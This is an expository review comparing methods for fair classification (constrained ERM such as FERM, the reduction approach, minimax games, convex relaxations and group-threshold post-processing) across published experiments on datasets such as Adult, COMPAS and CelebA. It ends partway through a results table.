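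The code released with the paper, *fair ERM*, includes sample runs on Adult in which the effect is smaller than in the published table. The linear SVM's DEO on test data falls from 0.109 to 0.033 and its accuracy from 0.808 to 0.796. With a Gaussian kernel and a smaller version of the data, accuracy hardly changes and the DEO falls only from 0.220 to 0.124. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because the 90% rule is meant to lower the DEO at some loss of accuracy. In both runs, the fair model's DEO was lower on the training data (0.010 and 0.078) than on the test data.

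The conference referees of Donini and colleagues' paper disagreed about its experiments. One found them convincing, and another complained that comparisons with closely related work were missing. A third accepted that FERM outperformed the methods of Hardt and Zafar, but objected that all the algorithms compared used the same linear representation. This referee suspected that some of the other methods cited in the paper could be both more accurate and fairer with a richer set of models, such as decision forests, and called this an important benchmark. The published paper still doesn't test the reduction, which was among those cited methods, although its supplement describes the reduction as consistent in both accuracy and fairness.

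### The tests of the reduction

Agarwal and colleagues used two base learners, logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They trained on a random 75% of each dataset and tested on the rest, for both demographic parity and equalised odds. Post-processing needs the group at decision time, so they gave every method the group as a feature. One of the reduction's main advantages is that it can work without the group at decision time, but these tests don't measure how well it does so.

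Besides post-processing and an unconstrained classifier, the experiments included two methods by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders that change the training data. One, reweighting, weights each combination of group and label so that the two are statistically independent in the weighted data. In the lender's data, people in group b who would repay make up 12% of applicants. If repayment were independent of group, they would make up 0.30 × 0.47 = 14.1%, so each of them gets a weight of 14.1/12 = 1.18. Defaulters in group b get 0.88. In group a, those who would repay get 0.94 and defaulters get 1.06.

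These are close to the weights of 1.1, 0.9, 0.957 and 1.043 that the reduction produced earlier with a multiplier of 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a grid search for equalised odds can produce reweighting's weights exactly. But reweighting sets the weights before training and, unlike the reduction, includes no check of the resulting decisions.

Relabelling first trains an ordinary classifier. It then changes the labels of training examples near the decision boundary until the groups have equal shares of positive labels, and retrains the classifier. It works only with two groups, so Agarwal and colleagues could not apply it to the four-group version of Adult.

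The results are curves of test error against constraint violation. Up to statistical uncertainty, the reduction matched or beat every other method on every dataset. Relabelling was often off the Pareto frontier. Reweighting was on the frontier but often left a substantial disparity. Post-processing left disparities that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes had more error than the reduction at a similar disparity.

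Agarwal and colleagues also tried weaker versions of the two data-changing methods, with weights closer to 1 or fewer changed labels, so that each gave a curve instead of a single point. The reduction still matched or beat them. Grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but on test data its results were very close to those of exponentiated gradient.

"Up to statistical uncertainty" allows for sizeable differences on the smaller datasets. The COMPAS test set has about 1,980 people, so if a classifier is wrong about a third of the time, the 95% margin on its error rate is about two percentage points in either direction. Another method could be a percentage point better than the reduction on COMPAS without the experiment detecting it. The margins are much narrower on Adult and the Dutch census, which have 12,000 and 15,000 test cases.

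Almost all the methods removed most of the disparity with little increase in error. The largest relative increase was on the Dutch census, which may be partly because the error could rise much further there than on Adult. A constant classifier satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, so imposing either should never raise the error above the constant classifier's. That error is about a quarter on Adult but nearly half on the Dutch census.

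The two papers report different results for post-processing, the only competing fairness method both tested. On Adult, Donini and colleagues measured a DEO of 0.10 after post-processing, although the method is meant to equalise such rates. On COMPAS they measured 0.21, which is worse than the untreated SVM. Adult's test set contains about 3,700 people with high incomes, so a gap of 0.10 is unlikely to be due to chance. The implementations probably differed, and FERM's lead may be partly due to a poor implementation of post-processing.

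### Why the two sets of results are not comparable

Adult and COMPAS appear in both papers, so it is tempting to read FERM's figures off the table and place them on the reduction's curves. Nearly everything about the two experiments differs:

| | FERM tests | Reduction tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness goal | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity; equalised odds |
| Reported violation | Gap between two groups | Largest deviation from the overall rate |
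| Models | SVMs and Lasso | Logistic regression and boosted trees |
| Final classifier | Deterministic | Randomised |
| Tolerance | Zero, on mean scores | 0.001 to 0.1, on rates |
| Test data | Ten repetitions, or Adult's standard test set | A random 25% |

The reduction's violation for equalised odds is the largest deviation across both true and false positive rates, so converting it gives only an upper limit on the DEO.

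Results from different papers may not be comparable even when the dataset has the same name. The ordinary SVM of Donini and colleagues misclassified 24% of COMPAS cases, while the COMPAS models of Cotter and colleagues and of Padh and colleagues misclassified about a third. Agarwal and colleagues included the COMPAS risk scores themselves among the features. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that enforce fairness during training, attributes differences in published performance to inconsistent preprocessing and splits into training and test data.

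Simson and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. Across nine publications, researchers had prepared a dataset of calls by a Portuguese bank in seven different ways. Simson and colleagues trained the same 13 models on each version and ranked them. The average correlation between versions was 0.75 for rankings by predictive performance but 0.04 for rankings by equalised odds, so the fairest model on one version could be among the least fair on another. They found similar instability in algorithms designed for fairness, taken from *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018).

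The ranking can also depend on how performance is measured. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses census data from Alabama to compare a new model with conventional models trained with exponentiated gradient. With age as the protected attribute, the conventional models had the better trade-off between accuracy and either equal opportunity or equalised odds. The new model did better when accuracy was replaced by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A randomised mixture of yes-or-no classifiers gives only coarse scores, so it does badly on this measure even when its decisions are accurate.

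The experiments also differ in tuning. Donini and colleagues chose regularisation strengths aiming for a low DEO, whereas Agarwal and colleagues varied the tolerance and describe no such search. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) found that the large variation in earlier studies of fairness methods was often due to a lack of hyperparameter tuning. If FERM's figures looked better than the reduction's on Adult, this could be due to the search over regularisation strengths rather than the constraint.

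## Experiments that run both approaches on the same data

A direct comparison would train FERM and the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues on the same people and features, with the same fairness goal, and evaluate both by their decisions on test data. The published experiments on linear models come close to this, but each omits one of the two methods or replaces it with a related one. In these experiments, neither approach is consistently better. Methods that count decisions during training close the gap between groups more reliably. Training with a convex constraint usually takes less computing time and, on the datasets where it closes the gap, loses about the same amount of accuracy.

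### FERM and ordinary logistic regression

In *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) reported results for linear SVMs and logistic regression on the five datasets that Donini and colleagues had used. They cited the reduction and its consistency proof but did not run the reduction, so their experiment compares FERM with ordinary training and other fairness methods, including their own rule for setting a threshold in each group. Luca Oneto and Massimiliano Pontil co-wrote both this paper and the FERM paper.

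Chzhen and colleagues split each dataset 30 times into 70% training and 30% test data, except for Adult, which has a standard test set. They tuned by the 90% rule and reported every method except post-processing both with and without the group as a feature. The table gives accuracy first and DEO second:

| Dataset | Logistic regression, with group | FERM, with group | Logistic regression, without group | FERM, without group |
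|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.79 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 0.04 | 0.71 / 0.11 | 0.75 / 0.05 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 / 0.16 | 0.76 / 0.04 | 0.73 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.07 |
| Adult | 0.81 / 0.12 | 0.77 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.01 |
| German | 0.67 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.05 | 0.68 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.06 |
| Drug | 0.80 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.23 | 0.79 / 0.10 |

When the group is a feature, the difference in DEO exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations on Arrhythmia, COMPAS and Drug. On German it is well below the sum, because the DEO of logistic regression has a standard deviation of 0.11. When the group is not a feature, the difference clearly exceeds the sum only on Drug. It equals the sum on Arrhythmia and is smaller on COMPAS and German. The differences in accuracy do not exceed the sum of their standard deviations on any of these four datasets.

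The results on the Adult dataset have no reported spread, but a loss of four or five points of accuracy on about 15,000 test cases is far too large to be chance.

When group membership was not an input to the classifier, FERM also did better than the constraint that Zafar and colleagues place on misclassified cases. FERM's DEO was equal or lower on every dataset except Drug, where the constraint had a DEO of 0.06 but an accuracy of only 0.66. On Adult, the constraint was one percentage point more accurate.

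Chzhen and colleagues probably took their results for FERM, the linear SVM, post-processing and the constraint on misclassified cases from Donini and colleagues, rather than replicating them independently. The two sets of results match to the second decimal, although the earlier paper describes ten repetitions and the later one describes 30. New random splits would be unlikely to reproduce all of those averages.

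The new logistic regression results differ from the linear SVM results by at most 0.02 in accuracy and 0.02 in DEO on every dataset, with or without the group. So if one paper tests a constraint on SVMs and another tests the reduction on logistic regression, the choice of loss is unlikely to explain a large difference between their results. The features, the split and the tuning are more likely causes.

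### FERM and a two-player game

Lohaus and colleagues compared FERM with a minimax method, the two-player game of Cotter and colleagues. Like the reduction, this method sets its multipliers by counting decisions, but it updates a single model by gradient descent instead of calling a training routine in each round.

Lohaus and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and gave no method the protected attribute as a feature. They trained FERM and the covariance constraint with the hinge loss, a squared penalty on the weights and a tolerance of zero. They used five-fold cross-validation to choose the regularisation strength with the best accuracy. The linear version of the game had no penalty on the weights, and its tolerance of zero applied to rates instead of mean scores. Its results depended on the number of passes through the data, so they chose a number between 1,000 and 5,000 for each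 dataset.

At a tolerance of zero, the covariance constraint and FERM's constraint are the same equation, because both require equal mean scores. Any difference between their results must come from the random splits or the tuning. On CelebA, the linear models gave these test results:

| Method | Gap in positive rates | Error | Gap in true positive rates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.25 | 16% | 0.26 | 16% |
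| Covariance constraint | 0.21 | 16% | 0.22 | 16% |
| FERM | 0.22 | 15% | 0.22 | 16% |
| Two-player game | 0.05 | 18% | 0.02 | 17% |
| Constant classifier | 0.00 | 48% | 0.00 | 48% |

The gaps have standard deviations of at most 0.03, and the test set has more than 190,000 images, so the difference between the game and the linear constraints is not due to chance. For equal opportunity, the game removed almost the whole gap and lowered accuracy by about one point. For demographic parity, it lowered accuracy by two or three points.

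The game did not achieve its small gap in positive rates by approaching a constant classifier. Applying FERM's classifier to a random 23% of people and giving everyone else one fixed prediction would reduce the gap to 0.05, but the error would be about 40%, compared with 18% for the game.

Tightening the linear constraint cannot help, because zero is already the lowest possible tolerance. Like SearchFair's classifier, the game's classifier for demographic parity removed most of the gap in decisions, but its relaxed gap stayed large, at 0.43.

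The results on the other datasets were less one-sided. On the Dutch census, the game did about as well as the linear constraints with a linear kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the game still closed the gap, but the linear constraints failed to. On Adult, every method that reached demographic parity produced a nearly constant classifier. Lohaus and colleagues had left education and capital gains out of the Adult features, which may have made accurate predictions harder. They report the same overall trend on COMPAS, German, and Communities and Crime.

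Tuning for accuracy alone put the linear constraints at a disadvantage. When Lohaus and colleagues instead selected settings by the 90% rule, or took the most accurate setting with a gap below 0.05 in cross-validation, the competing methods tended to become fairer. Tuning for accuracy alone isolates the effect of the constraint, but for someone choosing a classifier to use, how the constraint and the tuning perform together matters more, so for them the table understates what a well-tuned FERM can do.

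### Eight comparisons at a tolerance of zero

Padh and colleagues compared their neural network with the covariance constraint and the two-player game on four datasets. They copied the figures for both methods from Lohaus and colleagues and did not rerun them, so their tables are useful as a record of the earlier results but add no new evidence about the two approaches:

| Dataset and goal | No constraint: gap, error | Covariance constraint: gap, error | Two-player game: gap, error |
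|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 0.19, 17% | 0.20, 18% | 0.00, 24% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 0.18, 17% | 0.09, 20% | 0.06, 20% |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 0.20, 32% | 0.03, 42% | 0.04, 40% |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 0.23, 32% | 0.21, 33% | 0.01, 45% |
| Dutch census, demographic parity | 0.16, 18% | 0.03, 23% | 0.01, 25% |
| Dutch census, equal opportunity | 0.08, 18% | 0.01, 18% | 0.00, 19% |
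| CelebA, demographic parity | 0.20, 15% | 0.17, 15% | 0.01, 18% |
| CelebA, equal opportunity | 0.16, 15% | 0.16, 15% | 0.03, 16% |

The rows seem to mix linear and Gaussian-kernel models. The CelebA figures match the Gaussian-kernel results of Lohaus and colleagues, not the linear ones. The covariance constraint's demographic parity gap of 0.20 on Adult also suggests a Gaussian kernel, because Lohaus and colleagues describe the constraint's gaps on that dataset as reasonable with a linear kernel. By the same reasoning, its gap of 0.03 on the Dutch census suggests a linear kernel.

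The two methods reached gaps within 0.03 of each other in four of the eight comparisons: equal opportunity on Adult, demographic parity on COMPAS, and both goals on the Dutch census. The covariance constraint had the lower error in both Dutch comparisons, the game had the lower error on COMPAS, and they tied on Adult. These errors differed by at most two percentage points.

In the other four comparisons, the covariance constraint left a gap between 0.16 and 0.21, about the same as with no constraint. The game nearly closed the gap in all four, but the increase in error varied widely. For equal opportunity, error rose by one point on CelebA and by 12 points on COMPAS, where it reached 45%, compared with 46% for a constant classifier. A lender would have little use for either method's classifier on COMPAS, because the covariance constraint leaves it unfair and the game makes it almost as inaccurate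 as a constant classifier.

Setting the tolerance to zero also exaggerates how much accuracy the game loses. The game keeps the gap close to the tolerance, so it removes the last few hundredths of the gap even when this greatly reduces accuracy. With a permitted gap of 0.05 or 0.10, it might have kept much more accuracy on Adult and COMPAS. Testing a single tolerance can show whether a method closes the gap, but not which method has the better Pareto frontier.

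### A stronger relaxation and the regression reduction

In *Fair and Accurate Regression*, Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) compared their own convex relaxation with a regression version of the reduction, tracing the trade-off between accuracy and fairness over a range of tolerances. Agarwal, Miroslav Dudík and Zhiwei Steven Wu had published that version in 2019. Regression predicts numbers, such as a crime rate or a probability, so demographic parity has to hold at many thresholds. The constraint limits the largest difference, across 41 thresholds, between the share of the protected group with predictions above the threshold and the share of everyone with predictions above it.

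The relaxation belongs to constrained ERM, but it is tighter than FERM's. An exact formulation gives each person a variable z for each threshold, equal to 1 if the person's score is above the threshold and 0 if below. The usual convex relaxation lets z take any value between 0 and 1. Setting z to 1/2 for everyone then satisfies the fairness constraint whatever the weights are, so training returns the ordinary unfair model.

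Deza and colleagues prevent this by making fractions raise the loss. Setting z to 1/2 now replaces the person's score with an even mixture of two scores that average to it, one above the threshold and one at or below it. The person's loss is the average of the losses at those two scores. For example, suppose a creditworthy applicant has a score of 2 and the threshold is 0. Counting the applicant as approved gives a log loss of 0.13. Counting the applicant as half approved gives a loss of at least 0.36, which is the average for the lowest-loss mixture, scores of 0 and 4. Fractions can still make a solution to the relaxed problem appear fair, but they now increase its loss.

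The covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues is related to this relaxation but weaker. Deza and colleagues show that the constraint follows from the usual formulation if one drops even the requirement that z lie between 0 and 1.

They also tried improving the relaxation's solution by coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time and measures the actual shares above each threshold. The average training times, in seconds, were:

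| Task and data | Records | Reduction | Convex relaxation | Relaxation plus coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 191 | 4.9 | – |
| Linear regression, Law School sample | 2,000 | 136 | 3.9 | 45 |
| Linear regression, full Law School data | 20,649 | 1,417 | 56 | 628 |
| Logistic regression, Adult sample | 2,000 | 103 | 50 | 188 |

On linear regression, the relaxation was on average about 33 times faster than the reduction. The relaxation solves one convex problem, while the reduction solves a sequence of weighted classification problems. The advantage grew as the tolerance became stricter. On Communities and Crime, when the tolerance went from 0.5 to 0.01, the reduction's time rose from 76 to 407 seconds and the relaxation's from 3.9 to 5.3 seconds, so the relaxation went from 20 to 77 times faster.

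The relaxation was only twice as fast as the reduction on logistic regression, and with coordinate descent it was slower. It took about ten times as long on the Adult sample as on Communities and Crime, even though the two datasets have about the same number of records and both have more than 100 features. The log loss is the most likely reason, perhaps together with the different solver that Deza and colleagues used for it.

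These times matter mostly for tuning. Trying 30 regularisation strengths with ten-fold cross-validation requires 300 training runs. On Communities and Crime, these would take about 25 minutes with the relaxation and 16 hours with the reduction. On the Adult sample, they would take about four hours with the relaxation and nine with the reduction.

The experiment includes no running times for FERM or the reduction in ordinary classification, which has one threshold instead of 41. At a tolerance of zero, linear FERM needs one ordinary training run after preprocessing, while Fairlearn's version of the reduction makes up to 50 rounds. For a linear SVM or logistic regression, FERM should therefore be faster by a factor roughly equal to the number of rounds.

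### Accuracy and the randomised predictor

Deza and colleagues measured accuracy by how much the fairness constraint increased the loss compared with ordinary regression. On Communities and Crime, the relaxation had a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the reduction, and a penalty on the weights improved it further. On the Law School data, the relaxation's advantage was smaller. Once the fairness gap fell to a certain level, a stricter tolerance no longer changed the relaxation's solution, and only coordinate descent could reduce the gap further. On the Adult sample, logistic regression trained with the relaxation again had the better trade-off on both training and test data.

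The reduction returned a randomised predictor, as it does in classification. Deza and colleagues found that the models drawn with high probability were accurate but less fair, while those drawn with low probability were fair but inaccurate. Most people would therefore get their prediction from a model that breaks the fairness limit, and a few from one that predicts badly. The mixture meets the limit on average over all draws, but it may not contain any single model that a lender would want to use.

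This kind of dilution can greatly increase the error, as the lender's data show. The lender's classifier has an error of 18.8% and a gap in approval rates of 0.14. Suppose the only other model available rejects everybody, with an error of 47% and no gap. To reduce the gap to 0.10, the lender would have to use the second model for 29% of applicants, and the error would rise to 26.9%. A good mixture needs better component models, such as two accurate classifiers that favour different groups.

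For logistic regression, the scoring also puts a randomised predictor at a disadvantage, because Deza and colleagues report its expected log loss over the random draw. Suppose two models, each used half the time, give someone with a high income probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of having one. The expected log loss is 1.20, whereas a single prediction of 0.5, the average of the two, would have a log loss of 0.69. A few bad models that give the true outcome a low probability can therefore raise the expected log loss sharply, even if they change few yes-or-no decisions. The result on Adult is good evidence about predicted probabilities but weaker evidence about classification error.

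### Mild and strict limits

Convex relaxations work best when the fairness requirement is mild. Deza and colleagues tested this on small artificial datasets with 15 to 100 people, for which a branch-and-bound search could often find the exact optimum or get close to it. The search had an hour for each problem. They added unfairness to the objective as a penalty and measured how far each solution's objective was above the best proven lower bound, as a share of that objective:

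| Weight on fairness | Convex relaxation | Relaxation plus coordinate descent | Branch-and-bound search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 32.1% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| 0.50 | 56.2% | 36.5% | 12.7% |

On the datasets with 100 people, it was difficult to get the unfairness measure below 0.07 with the relaxation alone. Similarly, on CelebA, the linear constraint left a gap of about 0.2 even at its strictest setting. In theory, the reduction can find a mixture of models that meets any limit the user sets on the training data, because a constant prediction always satisfies demographic parity. That mixture may be inaccurate, as the lender's example shows.

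Deza and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on 1,000 records from CelebA, measuring fairness at a single threshold, as in ordinary classification. They did not test the reduction, but they could include the exact solution because the search finished within a few minutes with one threshold. They compared this solution with their own relaxation, the covariance constraint, and the upper and lower hinge bounds of Wu, Zhang and Wu. Each convex method had a level below which it could not reduce the gap, and this level was lowest for the strong relaxation with extra thresholds.

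The extra thresholds prevent training from fitting the fairness constraint too exactly. When the constraint applies only at a score of zero, training tends to leave many people's scores close to zero, where a small change in the features flips the decision, so a classifier that looks fair on the training data can be unfair on new data. Deza and colleagues therefore required parity at up to 15 thresholds between −3 and 3, even though only the decision at zero mattered. The exact solution for the single threshold did better on the training data, but the relaxation with many thresholds did slightly better on test data. Enforcing the constraint more exactly therefore does not guarantee a better classifier when the sample is small.

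### A comparison by log-likelihood

Do and colleagues compared more methods when they tested their convex penalty for logistic regression. They included FERM, both constraints of Zafar and colleagues, and methods for statistical parity and bounded group loss, the two goals of the 2019 reduction for regression. They varied each method's main setting and averaged results over 20 random splits on every dataset except Adult. Their penalised model was generally among the best, but they did not rank FERM and the reduction methods against each other.

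Their main measure of unfairness also differs from what either approach controls. Among people with the same true outcome, it compares the groups' average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that outcome. Two groups can have identical true positive rates while the model is much more confident about one of them. FERM is at a further disadvantage because an SVM produces scores, not probabilities.

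The dataset names are also misleading. The task on Drug was to predict methadone use, not heroin use. The groups were men and women on German and four racial groups on COMPAS. These results cannot be combined with the DEO figures above.

### Robust log loss and FERMI

Two other methods for logistic regression do not fit neatly into either family. One, by Ashkan Rezaei and colleagues (2020), starts from a game between a predictor and an adversary. The adversary chooses the labels' probabilities to maximise the log loss, but has to match certain averages in the training data, such as the mean income of people who repaid. Without a fairness constraint, the predictor's best strategy is ordinary logistic regression. When the fairness constraint is added to the predictor's side of the game, the result resembles a logistic regression with its probabilities cut off at certain values.

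"Minimax" has yet another meaning in this method. The adversary chooses labels, whereas in the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues it chooses how heavily to penalise each fairness violation. The aim is a classifier that still performs well when the training data describe the population imperfectly.

FERMI, by Andrew Lowy and colleagues, adds a penalty for statistical dependence between prediction and group. For demographic parity the penalty is

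Σ P(decision, group)² / (P(decision)·P(group)) − 1

where the sum runs over all combinations of decision and group. It is zero when the groups have equal approval rates, and about 0.017 for the lender's decisions. The formula works for any number of groups and classes. To train on small batches of data, Lowy and colleagues rewrite the penalty as a maximisation over an additional matrix, so the algorithm is again a minimax problem, but the user sets the weight of the penalty and no multiplier responds to counted decisions.

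Both methods apply their fairness terms to predicted probabilities. This avoids the worst weakness of FERM's constraint, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so one person's cannot offset many others. But equal average probabilities do not guarantee equal decisions. If everyone in group a has a probability of 0.6, and group b is evenly split between 0.9 and 0.3, both groups average 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves all of group a and half of group b. If the lender instead approved each person at random, with their predicted probability as the chance of approval, the approval rates would be equal.

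### Conditions that favour each approach

The choice depends mainly on whether equal mean scores lead to equal decisions on the data. When they do, as on the Dutch census with a linear model, constrained ERM is about as accurate as a minimax method, needs fewer training runs and gives one deterministic classifier. When they do not, as on CelebA, a method that counts decisions can close a gap that the linear constraint barely reduces, sometimes losing only one point of accuracy. A flexible kernel or a very strict limit is also a reason to use a method that counts decisions. A mild limit, many tuning runs or a ban on random decisions is a reason to use a convex constraint.

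Most of this evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods. Deza and colleagues had a stake in convex relaxation, so their accuracy results need confirmation more than their running times do. The results in favour of the two-player game are more convincing in this respect, because Lohaus and colleagues were promoting SearchFair, which competes with both approaches.

| Study | Base model | Fairness constraint | Datasets | Result | Who ran it |
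|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chzhen and colleagues | Linear SVM, logistic regression | Equal opportunity | Arrhythmia, COMPAS, Adult, German, Drug | With the group as a feature, FERM lowers the DEO by more than the spread on three datasets; no test of the reduction | Includes two authors of FERM |
| Lohaus and colleagues | Linear and Gaussian-kernel classifiers | Demographic parity, equal opportunity | CelebA, Adult, Dutch census and three others | Two-player game much fairer than FERM on CelebA; similar on the Dutch census with a linear kernel | Authors of SearchFair |
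| Padh and colleagues | Figures copied from the study above, apparently with mixed kernels | Demographic parity, equal opportunity | Adult, COMPAS, Dutch census, CelebA | Similar gaps in four of eight comparisons; game much fairer in the other four, at a cost of 1 to 12 points of error | Authors of the tanh surrogate |
| Deza and colleagues | Linear regression | Demographic parity at 41 thresholds | Communities and Crime, Law School | Convex relaxation about 33 times faster than the reduction, with an equal or better trade-off | Authors of the relaxation |
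| Deza and colleagues | Logistic regression | Demographic parity at 41 thresholds | Adult sample | Convex relaxation twice as fast, with lower log loss at a similar gap | Authors of the relaxation |
| Do and colleagues | Logistic regression, SVM | Several; unfairness measured by log-likelihood | Adult, Arrhythmia, COMPAS, Drug, German | Penalised logistic regression among the best; no ranking of FERM against the reduction | Authors of the penalty |

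## Large benchmarks and the comparison with post-processing

Constrained ERM and the reduction both build the fairness requirement into training. With post-processing, the lender instead trains the most accurate model it can, then sets a separate approval threshold for each group. If this works as well as the other two methods, the choice between those two matters much less. Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained more than 11,000 models to compare the approaches in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They concluded that post-processing is at least as good, but they tested it on tabular data and with access to each person's group at decision time.

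### The optimal threshold rule

Suppose the lender knew every applicant's exact probability of repaying. It would make the fewest mistakes by approving everyone above 1/2, a rule known as the Bayes classifier. Chzhen and colleagues proved that the most accurate classifier with equal true positive rates uses the same probabilities with a different threshold for each group:

threshold for group a = 1 / (2 − θ/P(in a and would repay))

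threshold for group b = 1 / (2 + θ/P(in b and would repay))

Here θ is the number that makes the two true positive rates equal. The proof assumes that no sizeable share of a group has exactly the same probability, and that some members of each group have a probability above 1/2.

For the lender, the two probabilities in the formulas are 0.35 and 0.12. With θ = 0.0255, the thresholds are 0.519 for group a and 0.452 for group b. The reduction of Agarwal and colleagues would reach the same thresholds with a multiplier of 0.1 on group a's true positive rate, if its base learner could represent the true probabilities. So with perfect information, post-processing and the reduction give the same classifier, and any difference in practice comes from imperfect models and limited data.

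Chzhen and colleagues estimate the probabilities with any standard method, such as logistic regression, and then choose θ on a second sample that needs no labels. They estimate a group's true positive rate by weighting each person by their estimated probability of being positive. If three applicants have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the lender approves the first two, the estimate is 1.5/1.8 ≈ 0.83. A lender could therefore tune its thresholds on recent applicants before knowing whether they will repay.

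Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended the theory to partial fairness and many other measures. They proved that, when decisions may depend on the group, the Pareto frontier consists of group-specific thresholds on the true probability. The frontier depends on the population and the chosen goals, and no training method can get beyond it. For some measures, the best rule has an upper threshold, so it prefers people with a lower probability of success, which few lenders would want to defend.

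### Exact and approximate equalised odds

Equalised odds is harder for post-processing because one threshold determines both a group's true and false positive rates. Two groups can rarely match on both rates unless the lender makes some decisions at random.

The lender's ordinary classifier has true and false positive rates of 0.80 and 0.20 in group a, and 0.75 and 0.10 in group b. If the lender has only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions to work with, it can equalise both rates with the fewest mistakes by rejecting a random 3% of the people the classifier approves in group a and approving a random 10% of those it rejects in group b. Both groups then have rates of 0.776 and 0.194, and mistakes per 1,000 applicants rise from 188 to 208.

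Allowing a tolerance greatly reduces the number of mistakes. If the lender permits a gap of 0.05 in each rate, it only has to approve about 6% of the rejected applicants in group b at random, and it makes 195 mistakes. If it has a full range of scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, it may not need to randomise. Cruz and Hardt use a linear programme to find the best combination for any tolerance, and they released it as a Python package called error-parity.

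### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

The tolerance matters because researchers had usually applied post-processing with exact equality, while the methods they compared it with allowed a gap. Suppose a training method makes 200 mistakes with a gap of 0.05, while post-processing makes 208 with exact equality and 195 with a gap of 0.05. The training method looks better than exact post-processing, but it is worse than post-processing with the same gap. Cruz and Hardt therefore compared every method with post-processing at the same gap.

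Cruz and Hardt also found that earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of the fairness method from that of the base model. A fairness method built on boosted trees may beat thresholds on a logistic regression simply because the trees predict better. To correct for this, they introduced "unprocessing", which keeps a trained fair model's scores and chooses the group thresholds that maximise accuracy, with no limit on unfairness. One can then compare the resulting accuracy directly with that of an ordinary model.

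The experiment used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records, and one from a smaller medical survey. Cruz and Hardt ran each census task with four racial groups and again with two, for 11 tasks in all. For each task, they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 model types. The base models were boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The fairness methods included both versions of the reduction, exponentiated gradient and grid search, but neither FERM nor the covariance constraint.

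On each task, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data, picked the most accurate, and post-processed that single model to every level of violation. On test data, the resulting curve matched or beat all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals. Exponentiated gradient was one of the best training methods, but it took about ten times as long as training the boosted trees alone. Solving the linear programme for post-processing usually took a few seconds.

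With four groups, the most accurate model was an ordinary boosted-tree model on two of the five census tasks. On the other three, it was a boosted-tree model trained with a fairness method, which was grid search in one case. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the fairness methods finding more accurate scores, perhaps because they used more computing power. A fairness method can therefore still provide good scores for post-processing.

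Some of the 11 tasks are weak tests. With two groups, the most accurate models on two of the census tasks had violations below 0.01 before any correction, so there was almost nothing for a fairness method to improve. The medical survey has only 49,075 records and gave wide confidence intervals. The four-group census results are the strongest evidence, since there is plenty of data and the initial violations are larger. On the income task, the violation of the most accurate model was 0.38 with four groups and 0.16 with two.

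### Decisions without the protected attribute

Group thresholds need each applicant's group at decision time, but the two training approaches can do without it. Chzhen and colleagues note that using the group may not be permitted, and Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) say in *ABCFair* that it is often infeasible in practice. The census data Cruz and Hardt used include race as a feature, and they did not run a separate comparison without it. Even if they are right, then, avoiding the need for group data at decision time is the main reason to prefer constrained ERM or the reduction.

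Chzhen and colleagues also derived an optimal rule for equal opportunity that does not use the group at decision time. Their printed formula leaves out the probability of each group given the features, so it holds only if the features reveal nothing about the group. With those probabilities restored, the rule is to approve an applicant with features x when

2·P(repay | x) + θ·[P(b and repay | x)/P(b and repay) − P(a and repay | x)/P(a and repay)] ≥ 1

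If the features reveal the group completely, this gives the two thresholds above. If they reveal it partly, applicants who resemble group b face a lower threshold than those who resemble group a. A classifier can thus favour one group without taking the group as an input, and Wilms and Heitz describe a training method that arrived at group-specific thresholds this way. The lender still generally gives up some accuracy, because a lender that can see the group could also use any rule that ignores it.

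### Thresholds on linear models

Cruz and Hardt's main result provides little evidence about a lender that must use a linear model. The best model on every census task used boosted trees, and no logistic regression, with or without a fairness method, was accurate and fair enough to appear in their close-up plots. The theory behind post-processing also requires scores close to the true probabilities, which a linear model may not provide.

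An invented example shows how post-processing can do worse than training under the constraint. Suppose half of each group would repay and the lender may use only one yes-or-no feature. The first feature predicts repayment correctly for 90% of group a but only 50% of group b, while the second is correct for 75% of both groups. With 70% of applicants in group a, the first feature has an error of 22% and the second 25%, so ordinary training picks the first. No threshold can make that feature informative in group b, so to satisfy equalised odds the lender must decide at random in group a as well, which raises the error to 50%. Training under the constraint would pick the second feature and keep the error at 25%. Woodworth and colleagues had already proved that post-processing can be suboptimal in special cases, though Cruz and Hardt found no such cases in their data.

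Chzhen and colleagues tested their thresholds on linear models, with the group as a feature. The table gives accuracy first and DEO second:

| Dataset | Logistic regression, post-processing of Hardt and colleagues | Logistic regression, thresholds of Chzhen and colleagues | FERM, linear SVM | Random forest, thresholds of Chzhen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.75 / 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.04 | 0.81 / 0.03 |
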